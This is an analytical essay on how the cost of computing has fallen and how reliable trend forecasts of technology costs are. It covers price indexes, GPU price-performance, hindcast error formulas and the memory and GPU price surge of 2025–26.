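Tuomi also rejected the popular claim that the price of computing halves every 18 months. He cited estimates that quality-adjusted desktop prices fell by 18% a year in 1976–89, 34% in 1989–94 and 41% in 1994–99, and converted these into halving times of 50, 28 and 24 months. The conversion is wrong. Those times are correct for prices that *rise* by 18%, 34% and 41% a year and double. A price that falls by 41% a year halves in

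12 × 0.693 / −ln(0.59) ≈ 16 months,

and the other two halving times should be 42 and 20 months. On these data, prices in the late 1990s were falling faster than the popular claim required. (Another study that he cites put the fall in 1995–2000 at only 17% a year, so the choice of method matters more than the arithmetic.)

The corrected figures still support his wider point that there was no steady exponential, since the log rate rises from 0.20 to 0.42 to 0.53. They also support Nordhaus's finding that the trend accelerated in the 1980s or soon after, though they adjust for quality differently than Nordhaus does.

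Kurzweil could accept most of this, because his claim is about computations per dollar across several technologies, and uneven transistor counts within one of them do not refute it. But the curve can accelerate only if prices keep falling faster, and after about 2005 their decline slowed.

### Slower processors after 2005

Until the early 2000s, smaller transistors made chips faster without making them use more power, a pattern called Dennard scaling. When a transistor's length shrinks by 30%, its area and power use halve, and it can switch about 40% faster. A chip of the same size can then hold twice as many transistors for the same power. Around 2004, a transistor's power use stopped falling in proportion to its area. Faster chips would have overheated, so clock speeds stalled.

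Manufacturers responded by putting several processors, or cores, on each chip. The gain from this depends on how much of a program can run in parallel. By a rule known as Amdahl's law, if a share p of the work can run on n cores at once, the program runs faster by a factor of

1 / [(1 − p) + p/n].

If 80% of a program's work can run in parallel, eight cores make the program 3.3 times as fast, and no number of cores can make it more than five times as fast.

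Flamm found the slowdown in tests of Intel's desktop processors. Their speed on single tasks in whole-number arithmetic grew by 58% a year in 1995–2000, 33% in 2000–04 and 17% in 2005–12. The later chips got only about 25% faster a year even when running several tasks at once, which suits extra cores.

Coyle and Hampton found a similar change in costs. Averaged over their four benchmarks, the cost of processor computing fell at a rate of 0.45 a year from 2000 to 2005 and 0.21 a year over the next decade. Including GPUs hardly changes this first slowdown. Even when they weighted GPUs by their share of computing in the world's top 500 supercomputers, the rate of decline slowed from 0.44 to 0.23.

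These estimates fit poorly with the working paper's conclusion that the decline had slowed since the mid-2010s "but not earlier". Hampton's *21st century progress in computing*, the peer-reviewed version of the paper, dates the slowdown from 2010. The working paper's regression can't determine when the slowdown began, because it allows the rate of decline to change only in 2005 and 2015. It uses 2005 to match the end of Dennard scaling and 2015 to space the changes evenly.

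Records of actual purchases are weak evidence for a later date. Butler, Mount and Hildreth (2013), in *Snowmass 2013 Computing Frontier Storage and Data Management*, charted what a million dollars had bought for several particle-physics experiments. Processing power per dollar doubled about every 1.3 years over three decades, a log rate of 0.53. They wrote only that the data did not exclude a marked slowdown from about 2010.

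### What the official price index missed

The official American price index for microprocessors showed a much worse slowdown, with prices falling by 48% a year in 2000–04 but only 6% a year in 2009–13. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel argued in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (2017) that most of this slowdown was measurement error.

The index appears to follow the price of each chip model over time. That works if sellers cut the prices of old chips when better ones appear. Intel used to do so, and every desktop chip it launched in 2000 and 2001 had a price cut within a year. Of the chips it launched after 2009, about 20% did. Suppose an old chip stays at $200 and a new one with 30% more performance also costs $200. The index shows no progress because neither price has changed, but each unit of performance now costs 23% less.

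Byrne and colleagues instead compared different chips, using prices from each chip's first year on sale. For each pair of neighbouring years they estimated

ln(price) = a + b ln(performance) + dD + u,

where D is 1 in the second year and 0 in the first, so d is the change in price for a given level of performance. They repeated this with technical features, such as clock speed and number of cores, in place of measured performance. The table converts their results to log rates.

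| Yearly fall in processor prices | 2000–04 | 2004–09 | 2009–13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official index | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Adjusted for performance | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Adjusted for technical features | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The middle row has no slowdown. Flamm concluded that this was most likely because the regression left out relevant variables. He argued that a benchmark score can't replace features such as on-chip memory, because they affect what a chip costs to make as well as how fast it runs. He also pointed to memory chips, whose prices mostly fell no more than half as fast in 2011–16 as in earlier decades.

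Forecasters face another difficulty because the middle row does not measure the cost of a computation. It would if b were 1, so that a chip with 10% more performance sold for 10% more. That was roughly true in 2000–03, but b was usually about 2.6 in the regressions from 2006 onwards. With b at 2.6, a 10% gain in performance at an unchanged price counts as a 22% fall in price, although the cost of a computation has fallen by only 9%. Part of the middle row's steadiness therefore probably comes from buyers paying a higher premium for fast chips while speed improved more slowly.

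A simpler calculation avoids this problem. Byrne and colleagues report that the list prices of new chips fell by 11% a year throughout 2000–13, while performance rose by 41% a year before 2004 and 29% a year afterwards. Together these imply that the cost of performance fell by 0.46 natural-log units a year before 2004 and 0.37 afterwards. The 0.37 is too high, because the 29% comes from a test that favours chips with many cores. The decline in cost therefore did slow, but by less than the official index implied.

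No new hardware technology caused the break in the trend around 2004. Chips made before and after it used the same kind of silicon transistor, which had reached a limit on heat. That fits the top of an S-curve, where progress slows as a technology nears its limits, and GPUs are the obvious candidate for a successor.

### Whether the curve depends on GPUs

The 2023 forum post claimed that Kurzweil's curve had held for 123 years. It added one new point to his chart, an AMD graphics card that cost $270 and could perform 21.4 trillion operations a second. Its only evidence for the years between 1995 and 2023 was the author's assurance that the points were on trend.

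The card delivers about 8 × 10¹³ operations per second per $1,000. Kurzweil's published formula gives 10¹⁶ for 2023, about 130 times as much. Inflation since 2001 explains less than a factor of two of that gap. The formula's value for 2016 already exceeds the card's level. The post used its own curve, drawn by eye, which may be why the card's data point seemed to fit.

Measuring speed in a different number format narrows the gap but does not close it. The post's comparison table, which mixes formats, lists Nvidia's RTX 4090 at 83 trillion operations a second. A commenter noted that the card could reach 1,321 trillion with eight-bit numbers and a shortcut that skips some of the arithmetic. That is still about a thirteenth of what the formula requires.

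The curve's slope fits worse than its level. By the post's estimate, price-performance on the curve was doubling every 0.93 years in 2023, a log rate of 0.75. The GPU rates from Coyle and Hampton and Epoch AI are about half that at best. The post also claimed that plain exponential forecasts made a decade ahead would have consistently underestimated progress over the past century. But on Nordhaus's figures, each decade from 1955 to 1985 was slower than the one before, so such forecasts would have overestimated progress in that period.

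A steady exponential holds up much better, but only if the switch to GPUs is included. Nordhaus's comparison of a supercomputer with a 2004 Dell computer implies that the Dell cost roughly $900 per billion operations a second. The 2023 AMD card cost a little over one cent for the same speed. That is about a 70,000-fold improvement in 19 years, or 0.59 a year in natural logs, almost the same as Nordhaus's rate for 1995–2006. Someone who stayed with ordinary processors would have gained about 15-fold by 2022 on Coyle and Hampton's average, or about 50-fold on their most favourable benchmark.

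Only part of the 70,000-fold difference is progress in hardware. GPUs improved about 70-fold between 2006 and 2022, which leaves a factor of about 1,000 to explain. A few more years of ordinary progress explain some of that. Comparing a graphics card with a complete computer could explain almost a factor of four, judging by the 2005 Dell and its processor. The card's figure is also a theoretical peak that real programs seldom reach, and the post chose a card that was unusually good value. The rest is the real advantage of GPUs on work that can run in parallel.

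Much of the GPUs' advantage belongs in the trend for AI training, which suits them well, but it counts towards the trend for computing in general only to the extent that people moved their work to GPUs. Hampton (2023), in *The cost of computing and the productivity puzzle*, estimated that computing had become about 100 times cheaper since 2000 if GPU use grew slowly, and nearer 300 times if it grew fast. Over 22 years, those are rates of 0.21 and 0.26 a year, about half of Nordhaus's average of 0.47 for 1945–2006.

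Switching to GPUs also raises price-performance only once. If AI chips keep improving at Epoch AI's estimate of 0.40 a year, price-performance would need another jump, of about 45-fold, to return to an average of 0.59 a year over the next twenty years. That jump would have to come from a new kind of hardware or a new way of counting operations.

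## Measuring how wrong trend forecasts have been

The trend in computing costs has broken more than once, but trend forecasts can still be useful if the breaks are small or rare. The usual way to check is to measure forecast errors with hindcasts. A hindcast uses only data from before a chosen past date to predict what came after it, and is then scored against what happened.

### Fitting the past and forecasting it

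A line fitted to a whole series is tested on the same data used to fit it, so a close fit can make trend forecasts seem more reliable than they are. The best straight line through Nordhaus's estimates for 1945 to 2006, for example, stays within a factor of eight of them all. But a forecast made in 1985 by extending the previous decade's rate of decline, 0.216 a year, would have predicted about a 9-fold fall in cost by 1995. Cost actually fell about 1,700-fold, so the forecast would have been wrong by a factor of almost 200.

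In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six formulas for predicting costs on data from 62 technologies. One, taken from Nordhaus, makes cost depend on both the date and cumulative production. This formula fit past costs well, but its forecasts were so erratic that they dropped it from the comparison.

This is probably because the date and cumulative production usually rise together, so a regression cannot separate their effects on cost. In a hypothetical case, cumulative production grows at a log rate of 0.3 a year and cost falls at the same rate. A regression could fit this perfectly with a time effect of +0.6 a year and an experience effect of −3, since 0.6 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.3. But if production growth slips to 0.2 a year, the formula predicts that cost will stop falling. This problem shows up in a hindcast that spans a change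 in production growth, but not in the goodness of fit.

### 6,391 forecasts

Farmer and Lafond ran the most useful hindcasts for this purpose because they also worked out how large the errors should be. They started with 66 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer, chosen mainly because data were available. They kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. The 13 they dropped include crude oil, refined sugar and nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen at 0.13 a year.

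For each technology and each possible starting year, the test averaged the five yearly changes before it in the logarithm of cost and projected that average forward from that year's cost. The projection started from the actual cost rather than from a fitted line because the method treats cost as a random walk with drift. Each forecast was scored for every later year in the data, up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts. A real forecaster would use much more data than five yearly changes, but a short window leaves more years to score.

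The forecasts are less varied than you might expect from that number. A series twice as long yields about four times as many forecasts, or more, until the 20-year limit takes effect. Going by the lengths that Farmer and Lafond list, the six longest series supply more than half of the forecasts, and American milk alone, with 79 years of data, supplies 1,270, a fifth of the total. Of the 53 technologies, 39 are chemicals or metals, and the four hardware technologies (transistors, DRAM memory chips, hard disks and laser diodes) contribute only 16% of the forecasts. When Farmer and Lafond gave every technology equal weight, the results were qualitatively the same.

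### How errors grow with the horizon

The error formula follows from the random walk in a few steps. Each year the logarithm of cost changes by a true average rate μ plus independent noise with standard deviation K. The forecaster estimates μ by averaging m past yearly changes, then forecasts τ years ahead. The error is

τ × (true rate − estimated rate) + (the sum of the next τ years' noise).

The variances of independent amounts add up, so τ years of future noise have a variance of K²τ. The estimated rate is an average of m noisy changes, so its variance is K²/m. Projecting it over τ years multiplies the error by τ and the variance by τ², which gives K²τ²/m. The expected squared error is therefore

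K²(τ + τ²/m).

The first term would remain even if the forecaster knew the true rate exactly. The second comes from not knowing it. Dividing by K² gives a normalized squared error of τ + τ²/m, which is the same for milk as for memory chips, and this is what allowed Farmer and Lafond to pool all their forecasts. (Because K also has to be estimated, the expected normalized squared error is larger by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 2 when m is 5.)

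The table gives the square root of τ + τ²/m, which is the typical error as a multiple of one year's noise.

| Years ahead | From 5 yearly changes | From 36 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 5.6 |

The two terms are equal when the horizon is as long as the data. At longer horizons, most of the expected squared error comes from error in the estimated rate. That share is 80% for a 20-year forecast based on five yearly changes, but only 36% for one based on 36. A forecaster who knows the price-performance of AI chips only since 2023 has about three yearly changes, so over three-quarters of the expected squared error in a ten-year forecast would come from the estimated rate.

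So far the formula assumes that one year's noise has no bearing on the next. In the data, a year of unusually fast progress tended to precede another one. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this by writing each year's change as

μ + vₜ + θvₜ₋₁,

where v is the new surprise each year and θ is the share of last year's surprise that recurs. Some of this pattern may come from the way people record costs, because averaging prices over each year creates it even when the underlying price is a pure random walk. With the same simple forecasts as before, the expected squared error becomes

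K²/(1 + θ²) × [−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)].

For long series and long horizons, Lafond and colleagues approximate this by multiplying the earlier formula by (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²). The multiplier is about 1.5 when θ is 0.25 and 1.9 when θ is 0.63.

### What the hindcasts found

Errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but with θ at zero the predicted squared errors were only about half as large as the real ones. Setting θ to 0.63 gave a good match from one year ahead to twenty. Farmer and Lafond then simulated thousands of datasets with the same number and length of series, and repeated the test on each. The real errors were typical of the simulations with θ at 0.63. With θ at 0.25, only about 1% of the simulations or fewer matched the predicted errors as poorly as the real data did. Yet 0.25 is roughly the average value when they estimate θ directly from the individual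 series.

Technologies that improved faster were also noisier. A straight line describes the relationship well:

K ≈ 0.02 + 0.76 × (yearly log rate of improvement).

A technology whose cost falls at 0.10 a year typically has noise (K) of about 0.10, and one whose cost falls at 0.45 has noise of about 0.36. Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this relationship, but they suggest that investors in technology may face a trade-off between risk and return, or that rapid improvement amplifies fluctuations. Forecasters can use the relationship to estimate noise when a series is too short to measure it directly. For AI chips improving at 0.40 a year, it suggests a K of about 0.32.

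At long horizons, progress tended to be slower than forecast. The bias was not statistically significant up to 11 years ahead, and beyond that the data quickly become sparse. Judging by the listed series lengths, only nine technologies have enough data for a 20-year forecast. They yield 121 such forecasts, 54 of them for milk. It would be rash to lower a forecast of progress in computing costs on that evidence.

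### Memory chips ten years ahead

DRAM, the main working memory of computers, is the closest thing in the dataset to a cost that AI developers pay today. Farmer and Lafond had 37 years of DRAM prices, with an average yearly change of −0.45 and noise of 0.38. The calculation for ten years ahead uses m = 36 and τ = 10.

1. The median change in the logarithm of cost is 10 × −0.45 = −4.5, and e^4.5 is 90. The median forecast is that memory becomes 90 times cheaper.
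2. The basic error term is 10 + 100/36 = 12.8.
3. With θ at 0.63, the full formula turns this into (−1.26 + 2.62 × 12.8)/1.40 = 23.1.
4. The standard deviation of the forecast is 0.38 × √23.1 = 1.83.
5. The 95% range is 4.5 ± 1.96 × 1.83, or 0.92 to 8.08. Memory becomes somewhere between 2.5 and 3,200 times cheaper.

The ends of that range correspond to average rates of 0.09 and 0.81 a year, so the price of memory could take anywhere from ten months to seven and a half years to halve. The direction is much more certain than the speed, because on these numbers the chance that memory would be no cheaper after ten years is under 1%.

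Even with unlimited past data, the range would be only slightly narrower, from about 4 to about 2,100, because most of the uncertainty comes from future noise. The choice of θ matters more. Setting θ to zero would narrow the range to 6 to 1,300, but judging by the hindcasts, outcomes would fall outside it too often.

Even if a slowdown like the one Flamm found in 2011–16 halved the rate of price decline for ten years, memory would still become about nine times cheaper, which is well inside this wide range. Over a single year the standard deviation is 0.39, so prices should rise in about one year in eight. A year of rising prices, as in 2026, therefore does not refute the trend unless the rise is very large.

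### Whether breaks defeat forecasting

Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that their data contain several clear structural breaks, but argue that breaks are not large or common enough to prevent forecasting. They did not model the breaks, but they left them in the data, so the forecast errors they measured include the breaks' effects.

Farmer and Lafond's best evidence for constant rates of progress is that forecast errors shrank as they used more past data, from 4 yearly changes to 16, by about as much as the formula predicts for constant rates. If rates had kept changing, old data would have been misleading, and forecasts based on a short window would have been the most accurate. They saw the same pattern with windows of up to 35 changes, although fewer than a third of the technologies have enough data for windows longer than 16, and only five have enough for 35.

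The claim fits computing as a whole less well. Each row below shows a forecast that extends the latest rate for another ten years, alongside what actually followed. The rates come from Nordhaus, except in the last row, which uses Coyle and Hampton's average for ordinary processors.

| Forecast from | Forecast fall in cost | Actual fall | Size of the miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 1.1-fold | 91-fold | 86 times more progress |
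| 1955 | 91-fold | 70-fold | 1.3 times less |
| 1965 | 70-fold | 38-fold | 1.9 times less |
| 1975 | 38-fold | 9-fold | 4.3 times less |
| 1985 | 9-fold | 1,700-fold | 190 times more progress |
| 1995 | 1,700-fold | 440-fold | 3.9 times less |
| 2005 | 90-fold | 8-fold | 11 times less |

This hindcast is rough because Nordhaus fitted all his slopes together, so data from later machines affected each one, but the pattern is clear enough. The error formula allows for five of the seven misses, but not for those of 1985 and 1945. For the 1985 miss to fall inside the 95% range of a forecast from ten years of data, yearly noise would have to be at least 0.45, while a technology improving at 0.216 a year typically has noise of 0.18. For the 1945 miss, noise would have to be above 0.5, even with a century of data.

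Both of those failures were accelerations. The formula probably understates uncertainty most just before an acceleration, because slow, steady progress leads to a small estimate of the noise. When progress was slower than forecast, which matters more to someone worried about a shock, the worst miss in the table is a factor of 11 over ten years. So Farmer and Lafond are right about the typical decade and about averages across the 53 technologies, but their ranges can still fail badly for a single technology, as they have twice for computing since the war.

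Farmer and Lafond also chose the 53 technologies by using each one's whole history to decide whether it was improving, which nobody could have done at the time of the forecast. A technology that improved for ten years and then stalled was more likely to be dropped, along with the failed forecasts it would have produced. They say they are interested in technologies that improve, and report that removing a random half of the 53 made little difference. That check cannot measure the effect of leaving out the other 13. The filter hardly matters for computing hardware, which would pass any such test. But people study the cost of computing because it fell so spectacularly, which is also selection with hindsight.

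We can learn little about wars from these data. Much of the chemical data comes from a book published in 1972, and any series that ends around that year and covers 26 years or less began after 1945. Probably only the series for milk, aluminium and magnesium go back far enough to include the Second World War.

A war would also affect many technologies at once, whereas the simulations generate each technology's costs separately. Shared shocks can greatly reduce how much evidence a large dataset contains. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) used data on the cost of installing solar power in 42 countries, but the costs moved together so closely that they were worth only five to nine independent series. Similarly, if 30 chemicals all got cheaper in the calm and prosperous 1960s, their price declines are closer to a single observation of a good decade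 than to 30 independent observations.

The gap between the two values of θ raises the question of what the higher one measures. Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 because it makes the predicted errors as large as the real ones. But changes in the rate of progress, which the model leaves out, would also make the real errors large. The higher θ may therefore be compensating for those changes rather than measuring how much of one year's surprise recurs in the next.

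They concede that θ probably varies between technologies, which would make their single value a misspecification, and that short series give poor estimates of it. They also tried noise with more frequent extreme values, but this raised errors mainly at short horizons and so could not explain the gap. They defend 0.63 on the grounds that it predicts the errors well at every horizon. Lafond and colleagues later had the same difficulty with experience curves. Direct estimates averaged 0.19, while the value that best matched the errors was about 0.4 and shifted with the window and the horizon. They took the shifting as a sign that the process was changing over time or that the model was wrong.

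If θ is absorbing breaks, a range calculated with θ = 0.63 already includes an average allowance for them, and a forecaster who adds a separate allowance for ordinary breaks counts them twice. In the DRAM example, raising θ from 0.25 to 0.63 widens the ten-year range by as much as adding uncertainty of about 0.08 a year to the future rate. That would cover modest slowdowns, but it is far smaller than the change of 0.53 a year around 1985, so a rare, very large break still needs separate treatment.

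### Time trends and experience curves

The forecasts so far treat cost as a function of time. If production drives cost down, experience curves, which predict cost from cumulative production, should forecast better. Nagy and colleagues tested this in their 2013 hindcasts by fitting each formula to the data up to a given year, extending it, and scoring the result. After they dropped the erratic formula, five remained, with about 7,500 forecasts each. The experience curve did best, but the time trend was close behind, and the difference in how fast their errors grew was borderline statistically significant. A formula based on each year's production instead of the cumulative total did worse at short horizons. Adding yearly production to the experience curve made long-range forecasts worse, probably because the extra parameter fitted noise.

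For all five formulas, the square root of the logarithmic error started between 0.16 and 0.19 and rose by about 0.025 a year. The charts use base-10 logarithms, so the typical error was about a factor of 1.5 after ten years and nearly 3 after twenty. These figures describe a typical technology in a sample where most improve slowly, so they are far too small for computing. Errors also differed about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas, so choosing between time and production as the basis for a forecast matters less than knowing how noisy the technology is.

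The comparison even favoured the experience curve, because its hindcasts used the production that actually followed, which a real forecaster would have to predict. Lafond and colleagues gave the experience curve the same advantage and still found it only slightly better. For solar panels, the unexplained yearly noise was 0.145 with the experience curve and 0.153 with the time trend, and both methods projected a fall of 0.121 a year.

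They also explained why the methods agree so closely. Cumulative production is a running total, so it smooths out the ups and downs of yearly output. If production grows at an average log rate g, the yearly fluctuations in the growth of the total are approximately

(fluctuations in production growth) × √tanh(g/2),

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. With production growing at 0.3 a year and fluctuations of 0.2, the total fluctuates by less than 0.08. A regression has little to work with when one of its variables is nearly a straight line. An earlier study by Alberth (2008) had found experience curves vastly superior to time trends, but it scored forecasts by doublings of production, not by years.

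Hindcasts from calm periods cannot settle whether time or experience explains falling costs. Nagy and colleagues wrote that settling this would take cases where production departs from exponential growth, which their database lacked. American war production in the 1940s is such a case, and Lafond and colleagues found that time and experience mattered about equally in it. Nagy and colleagues also suspected that time trends would do worse over long periods, because progress in information technology had sped up over the decades.

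While production grows steadily, a time trend forecasts costs nearly as well as an experience curve, which relates cost to cumulative production. Forecasters should consider an experience curve when demand jumps or collapses, but they then have to decide which production to count. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of equipment for making hydrogen from water, found that reasonable assumptions about how learning spreads between product variants and regions gave materially different forecasts, even with the same fall in cost per doubling of production. For AI chips, forecasters would have to choose between counting every GPU ever made and counting only those of the current design.

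### Experts and recent forecasts

Trend forecasts with wide errors may still be the best available. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared trend forecasts with expert forecasts for six energy technologies. They used two kinds of model, time trends and experience curves, to produce forecasts from various past years, collected forecasts that experts had made, and scored both against actual costs in 2019. The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' median forecasts were closer to it.

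Both methods underestimated progress in most cases. The median cost forecasts were too high for five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, which interviews the researchers. The researchers warn against generalizing from these results, which cover a few related technologies over ten years at most. Meng and colleagues attribute the shared error to structural change across the energy sector, driven by policy, market and social forces. If they are right, the five misses largely reflect a single break that both trend forecasts and experts failed to predict.

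*Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* compares expert surveys from 2015 and 2020. Costs fell so much faster than expected between the two that the second survey put costs in 2050 at half the level predicted in the first. Experts have also been too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond cite work showing that forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. The long-range trend forecasts in their own hindcasts were too optimistic as well. Because forecasts have been wrong in both directions, there is no standard correction to apply.

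Experts may be more useful when they are asked easier questions. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex and customized a technology's components are, and the analyst then looks up how fast costs have fallen for similar technologies. In a check on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. The method could help forecast costs for a new kind of chip that has no price history, although three energy technologies are a small test.

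Farmer and Lafond's forecast for solar panels is now old enough to score. They started from $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013, with a yearly change of −0.10, noise of 0.15 and 33 past changes. For 2023, their formula gives a median of 30 cents and a 95% range from 7 cents to $1.26. Baumgärtner and Farmer put the 2023 cost at about 26 cents, in dollars of a slightly later year. The median was very close, but this is a weak test of the range, which was wide enough to include a 50% price rise.

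Baumgärtner and Farmer report that renewable costs have typically stayed within the 95% ranges forecast by this method. Their new hindcasts cover only how far each country's installation costs differ from the world average. They did not retest the global trends because a test on two short series would be meaningless.

*Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend methods, reports that Zhang and colleagues fitted the original Moore's law to processors' transistor counts from 1970 to 2014, and their prediction ranges covered all the counts from 2014 to 2018. That is reassuring about transistor counts over four years, but it has little bearing on cost, whose decline had slowed well before then while transistor counts kept rising.

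Baumgärtner and Farmer's most useful new idea is to forecast each part of a cost separately. The price of wind turbines has fallen by about 4% a year, but the other costs of building a wind farm have not fallen. As turbines get cheaper, those other costs make up more of the total, so Baumgärtner and Farmer expect the cost of wind power to level off at around $35 per megawatt-hour. Their forecast for solar power does not level off, because installation costs have fallen about as fast as panel prices.

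The same arithmetic could slow the decline in computing costs without any shock. Suppose chips make up 80% of the cost of a computation and get cheaper at 0.40 a year, while the other 20%, such as buildings and cooling, stays constant. (These numbers are invented, and in practice more efficient chips would reduce some of the other costs too.) The total cost at first falls at 0.32 a year, but by the tenth year it is falling at less than 0.03 a year. After ten years, computing is 4.7 times cheaper, instead of the roughly 25 times cheaper it would be if the initial rate had continued. A break test on the total would find a large slowdown, even though the trend in chip prices didn't change.

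## Judging a shock in progress: memory and GPU prices in 2025 and 2026

During a shock, a forecaster has to decide how much to change a forecast without knowing how the shock will end. The DRAM parameters from the hindcasts implied about a one-in-eight chance that prices would rise in any single year, so a small rise would have been little reason to change the forecast, but the rise that began in 2025 was much larger.

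### How far memory prices rose

The market research firm Counterpoint put DRAM revenue at nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 369% in a year, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. Another firm, TrendForce, put it at $192.6 billion, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). A year earlier, the Korean chipmaker SK hynix had sold $13.75 billion of DRAM, or 33.2% of the market, according to Evertiq's *Global DRAM revenue jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025). The whole market was therefore worth about $41.4 billion, which means revenue rose about 365% in a year, close to Counterpoint's figure.

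Most of this growth came from higher prices. If DRAM shipments, measured in bits, grew 14% in the year, as shipments of flash memory (which stores files) did, the average DRAM price rose 4.1-fold, or 1.41 natural-log units. Counterpoint's *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record* (Choi, 2026) gives that 14% figure for flash, along with 6% growth in the quarter. TechRadar puts the growth in DRAM shipments at only about 4%, which would mean a 4.5-fold price rise if it covered the same year as the 369% revenue growth. But the 4% is growth during the quarter, as Le Monde Informatique's *Le chiffre d'affaires mondial de la DRAM bondit de 369 %* (2026) makes clear.

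Changes in product mix could also move the average price. DRAM makers sell DDR for servers and PCs, low-power LPDDR for phones, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the processor in an AI chip. Le Monde Informatique reports that DDR revenue rose 500% in a year and LPDDR revenue nearly 400%, while HBM revenue only about doubled. Following a single product avoids the problem. TechRadar gives the contract price of one 16-gigabit DDR5 chip as $8.70 in October 2025 and $48 in September 2026, a 5.5-fold rise in eleven months that a shift towards more expensive products can't explain.

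DRAM prices are still rising, but more slowly. TrendForce expects conventional DRAM (all DRAM except HBM) to rise another 10–15% in the last quarter of 2026. Its forecasts for the four quarters of 2027 are 5–10%, 3–8%, 0–5% and 0–5%, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Compounded, these amount to a further rise of 8–31% over 2027.

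### How unusual the rise was

The DRAM parameters imply an expected yearly change of −0.45 and a one-year standard deviation of 0.385. The score is the gap between the actual and expected change, divided by that standard deviation. The last column assumes that nobody expected prices to fall.

| Comparison | Rise in log units | Score | Score if no fall was expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter on third quarter, shipments up 4% | 1.51 | 5.1 | 3.9 |
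| Third quarter on third quarter, shipments up 14% | 1.41 | 4.8 | 3.7 |
| All of 2026 on all of 2025, shipments up 14% | 1.29 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| One 16-gigabit DDR5 chip, over eleven months | 1.71 | 5.6 | 4.4 |

The third row is the fairest comparison, because the parameters come from yearly data and the price in a single quarter may be near its peak. It cautiously assumes that revenue in the fourth quarter of 2026 equals the third quarter's, which puts DRAM revenue for the year at about $640 billion. TechInsights' *McClean Report April 2026* (2026) forecast $706 billion for all memory chips, which now looks too low.

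The parameters are probably out of date. Server memory cost about $1 a gigabit at the peak of the previous boom in 2018, according to Counterpoint figures reported by TechRadar. The average price for all DRAM reached $1.90 in the third quarter of 2026 after rising 4.1-fold in a year, which implies a price of about 46 cents a year earlier. The price therefore fell at a rate of only about 0.11 a year between 2018 and 2025. The two figures cover different products, but at a rate of 0.45 the price would have fallen to about 4 cents. The slower decline fits Flamm's finding that memory prices were already falling more slowly by 2011–16, and it makes the last column of the table the better guide.

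The estimate of noise is harder to update. Farmer and Lafond's relationship between the speed of improvement and noise implies noise of only 0.10 for a technology improving at 0.11 a year, which would give the rise a score of about 14. Noise that low is hard to believe for a market that Miley (2026), in *Investors Grapple with an Extraordinary Memory Chip Boom*, calls historically cyclical. Farmer and Lafond's relationship describes a typical technology, and memory is noisier than its recent slow progress would suggest.

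A score of 3.4 corresponds to a chance of about one in 1,000 in a given year, after allowing for the noise being estimated from 36 yearly changes. A score of 4.5 corresponds to about one in 30,000. But anyone who examines DRAM *because* its price soared has picked it for being surprising, much as someone might pick a break date from a chart. Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies would have 1,060 yearly changes over 20 years, so a one-in-1,000 surprise should occur about once. The scores are good evidence that something outside ordinary noise happened to memory, but they don't show whether it will last.

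### Scarcity and production cost

Higher seller margins, rather than higher production costs, seem to account for nearly all of the price increase. GamesBeat's *Memory chip prices soar up to 90% in Q1 2026* (2026) reports that makers were heading for record operating margins in early 2026. TechRadar reports that Samsung made a record operating profit of roughly $80 billion in the third quarter, even though its phone business lost money.

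In a hypothetical example, a memory chip costs $60 to make and sells for $100. If the price rises to $410 while the production cost stays the same, the margin goes from 40% to 85%. A series of production costs would correctly show nothing unusual, while a series of prices would correctly show the worst setback in its history. The price determines how much memory AI developers can afford now. Production cost matters more for the long-run forecast, because it limits how far the price can fall once supply catches up.

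Scarcity has already taken a large share of AI budgets. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash memory will make up 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026. If memory cost 3.6 times as much as in 2025, the same memory would have made up about 13 of every 100 dollars at the old prices, and the whole purchase would have cost $66. The price rise therefore made a typical basket of equipment and buildings about 1.5 times as expensive. In log terms that is 0.42, or about one year of progress in AI chips at Epoch AI's estimated rate of 0.40. (Capital spending also covers ordinary servers and storage, so the effect on AI training alone could be smaller.)

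TrendForce expects cloud companies' total capital spending to rise 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027, when memory's share would reach 68%. If total spending was 100 in 2025, it would be 198 in 2026 and 297 in 2027. Between 2026 and 2027, spending on memory would rise from 93 to 202, and spending on everything else would fall from 105 to 95.

That forecast may be too high. TrendForce's later price forecasts imply that average memory prices will be roughly 50% higher in 2027 than in 2026. For their spending on memory to more than double, the cloud companies would also have to buy over 40% more of it while supply is short. They could do so only by taking a lot of memory from other buyers, such as PC and phone makers.

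### What happened to GPU rents

The rent for a given GPU is a useful measure of scarcity because the chip's performance doesn't change. On the spot market, where customers rent without a long contract, rents for Nvidia's B200 were 28% higher in November 2026 than in May. This figure comes from Silicon Data, which compiles rental prices, as reported in the Chinese news site 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. Rents rose 22% on 12-month contracts and 14% on 24-month contracts.

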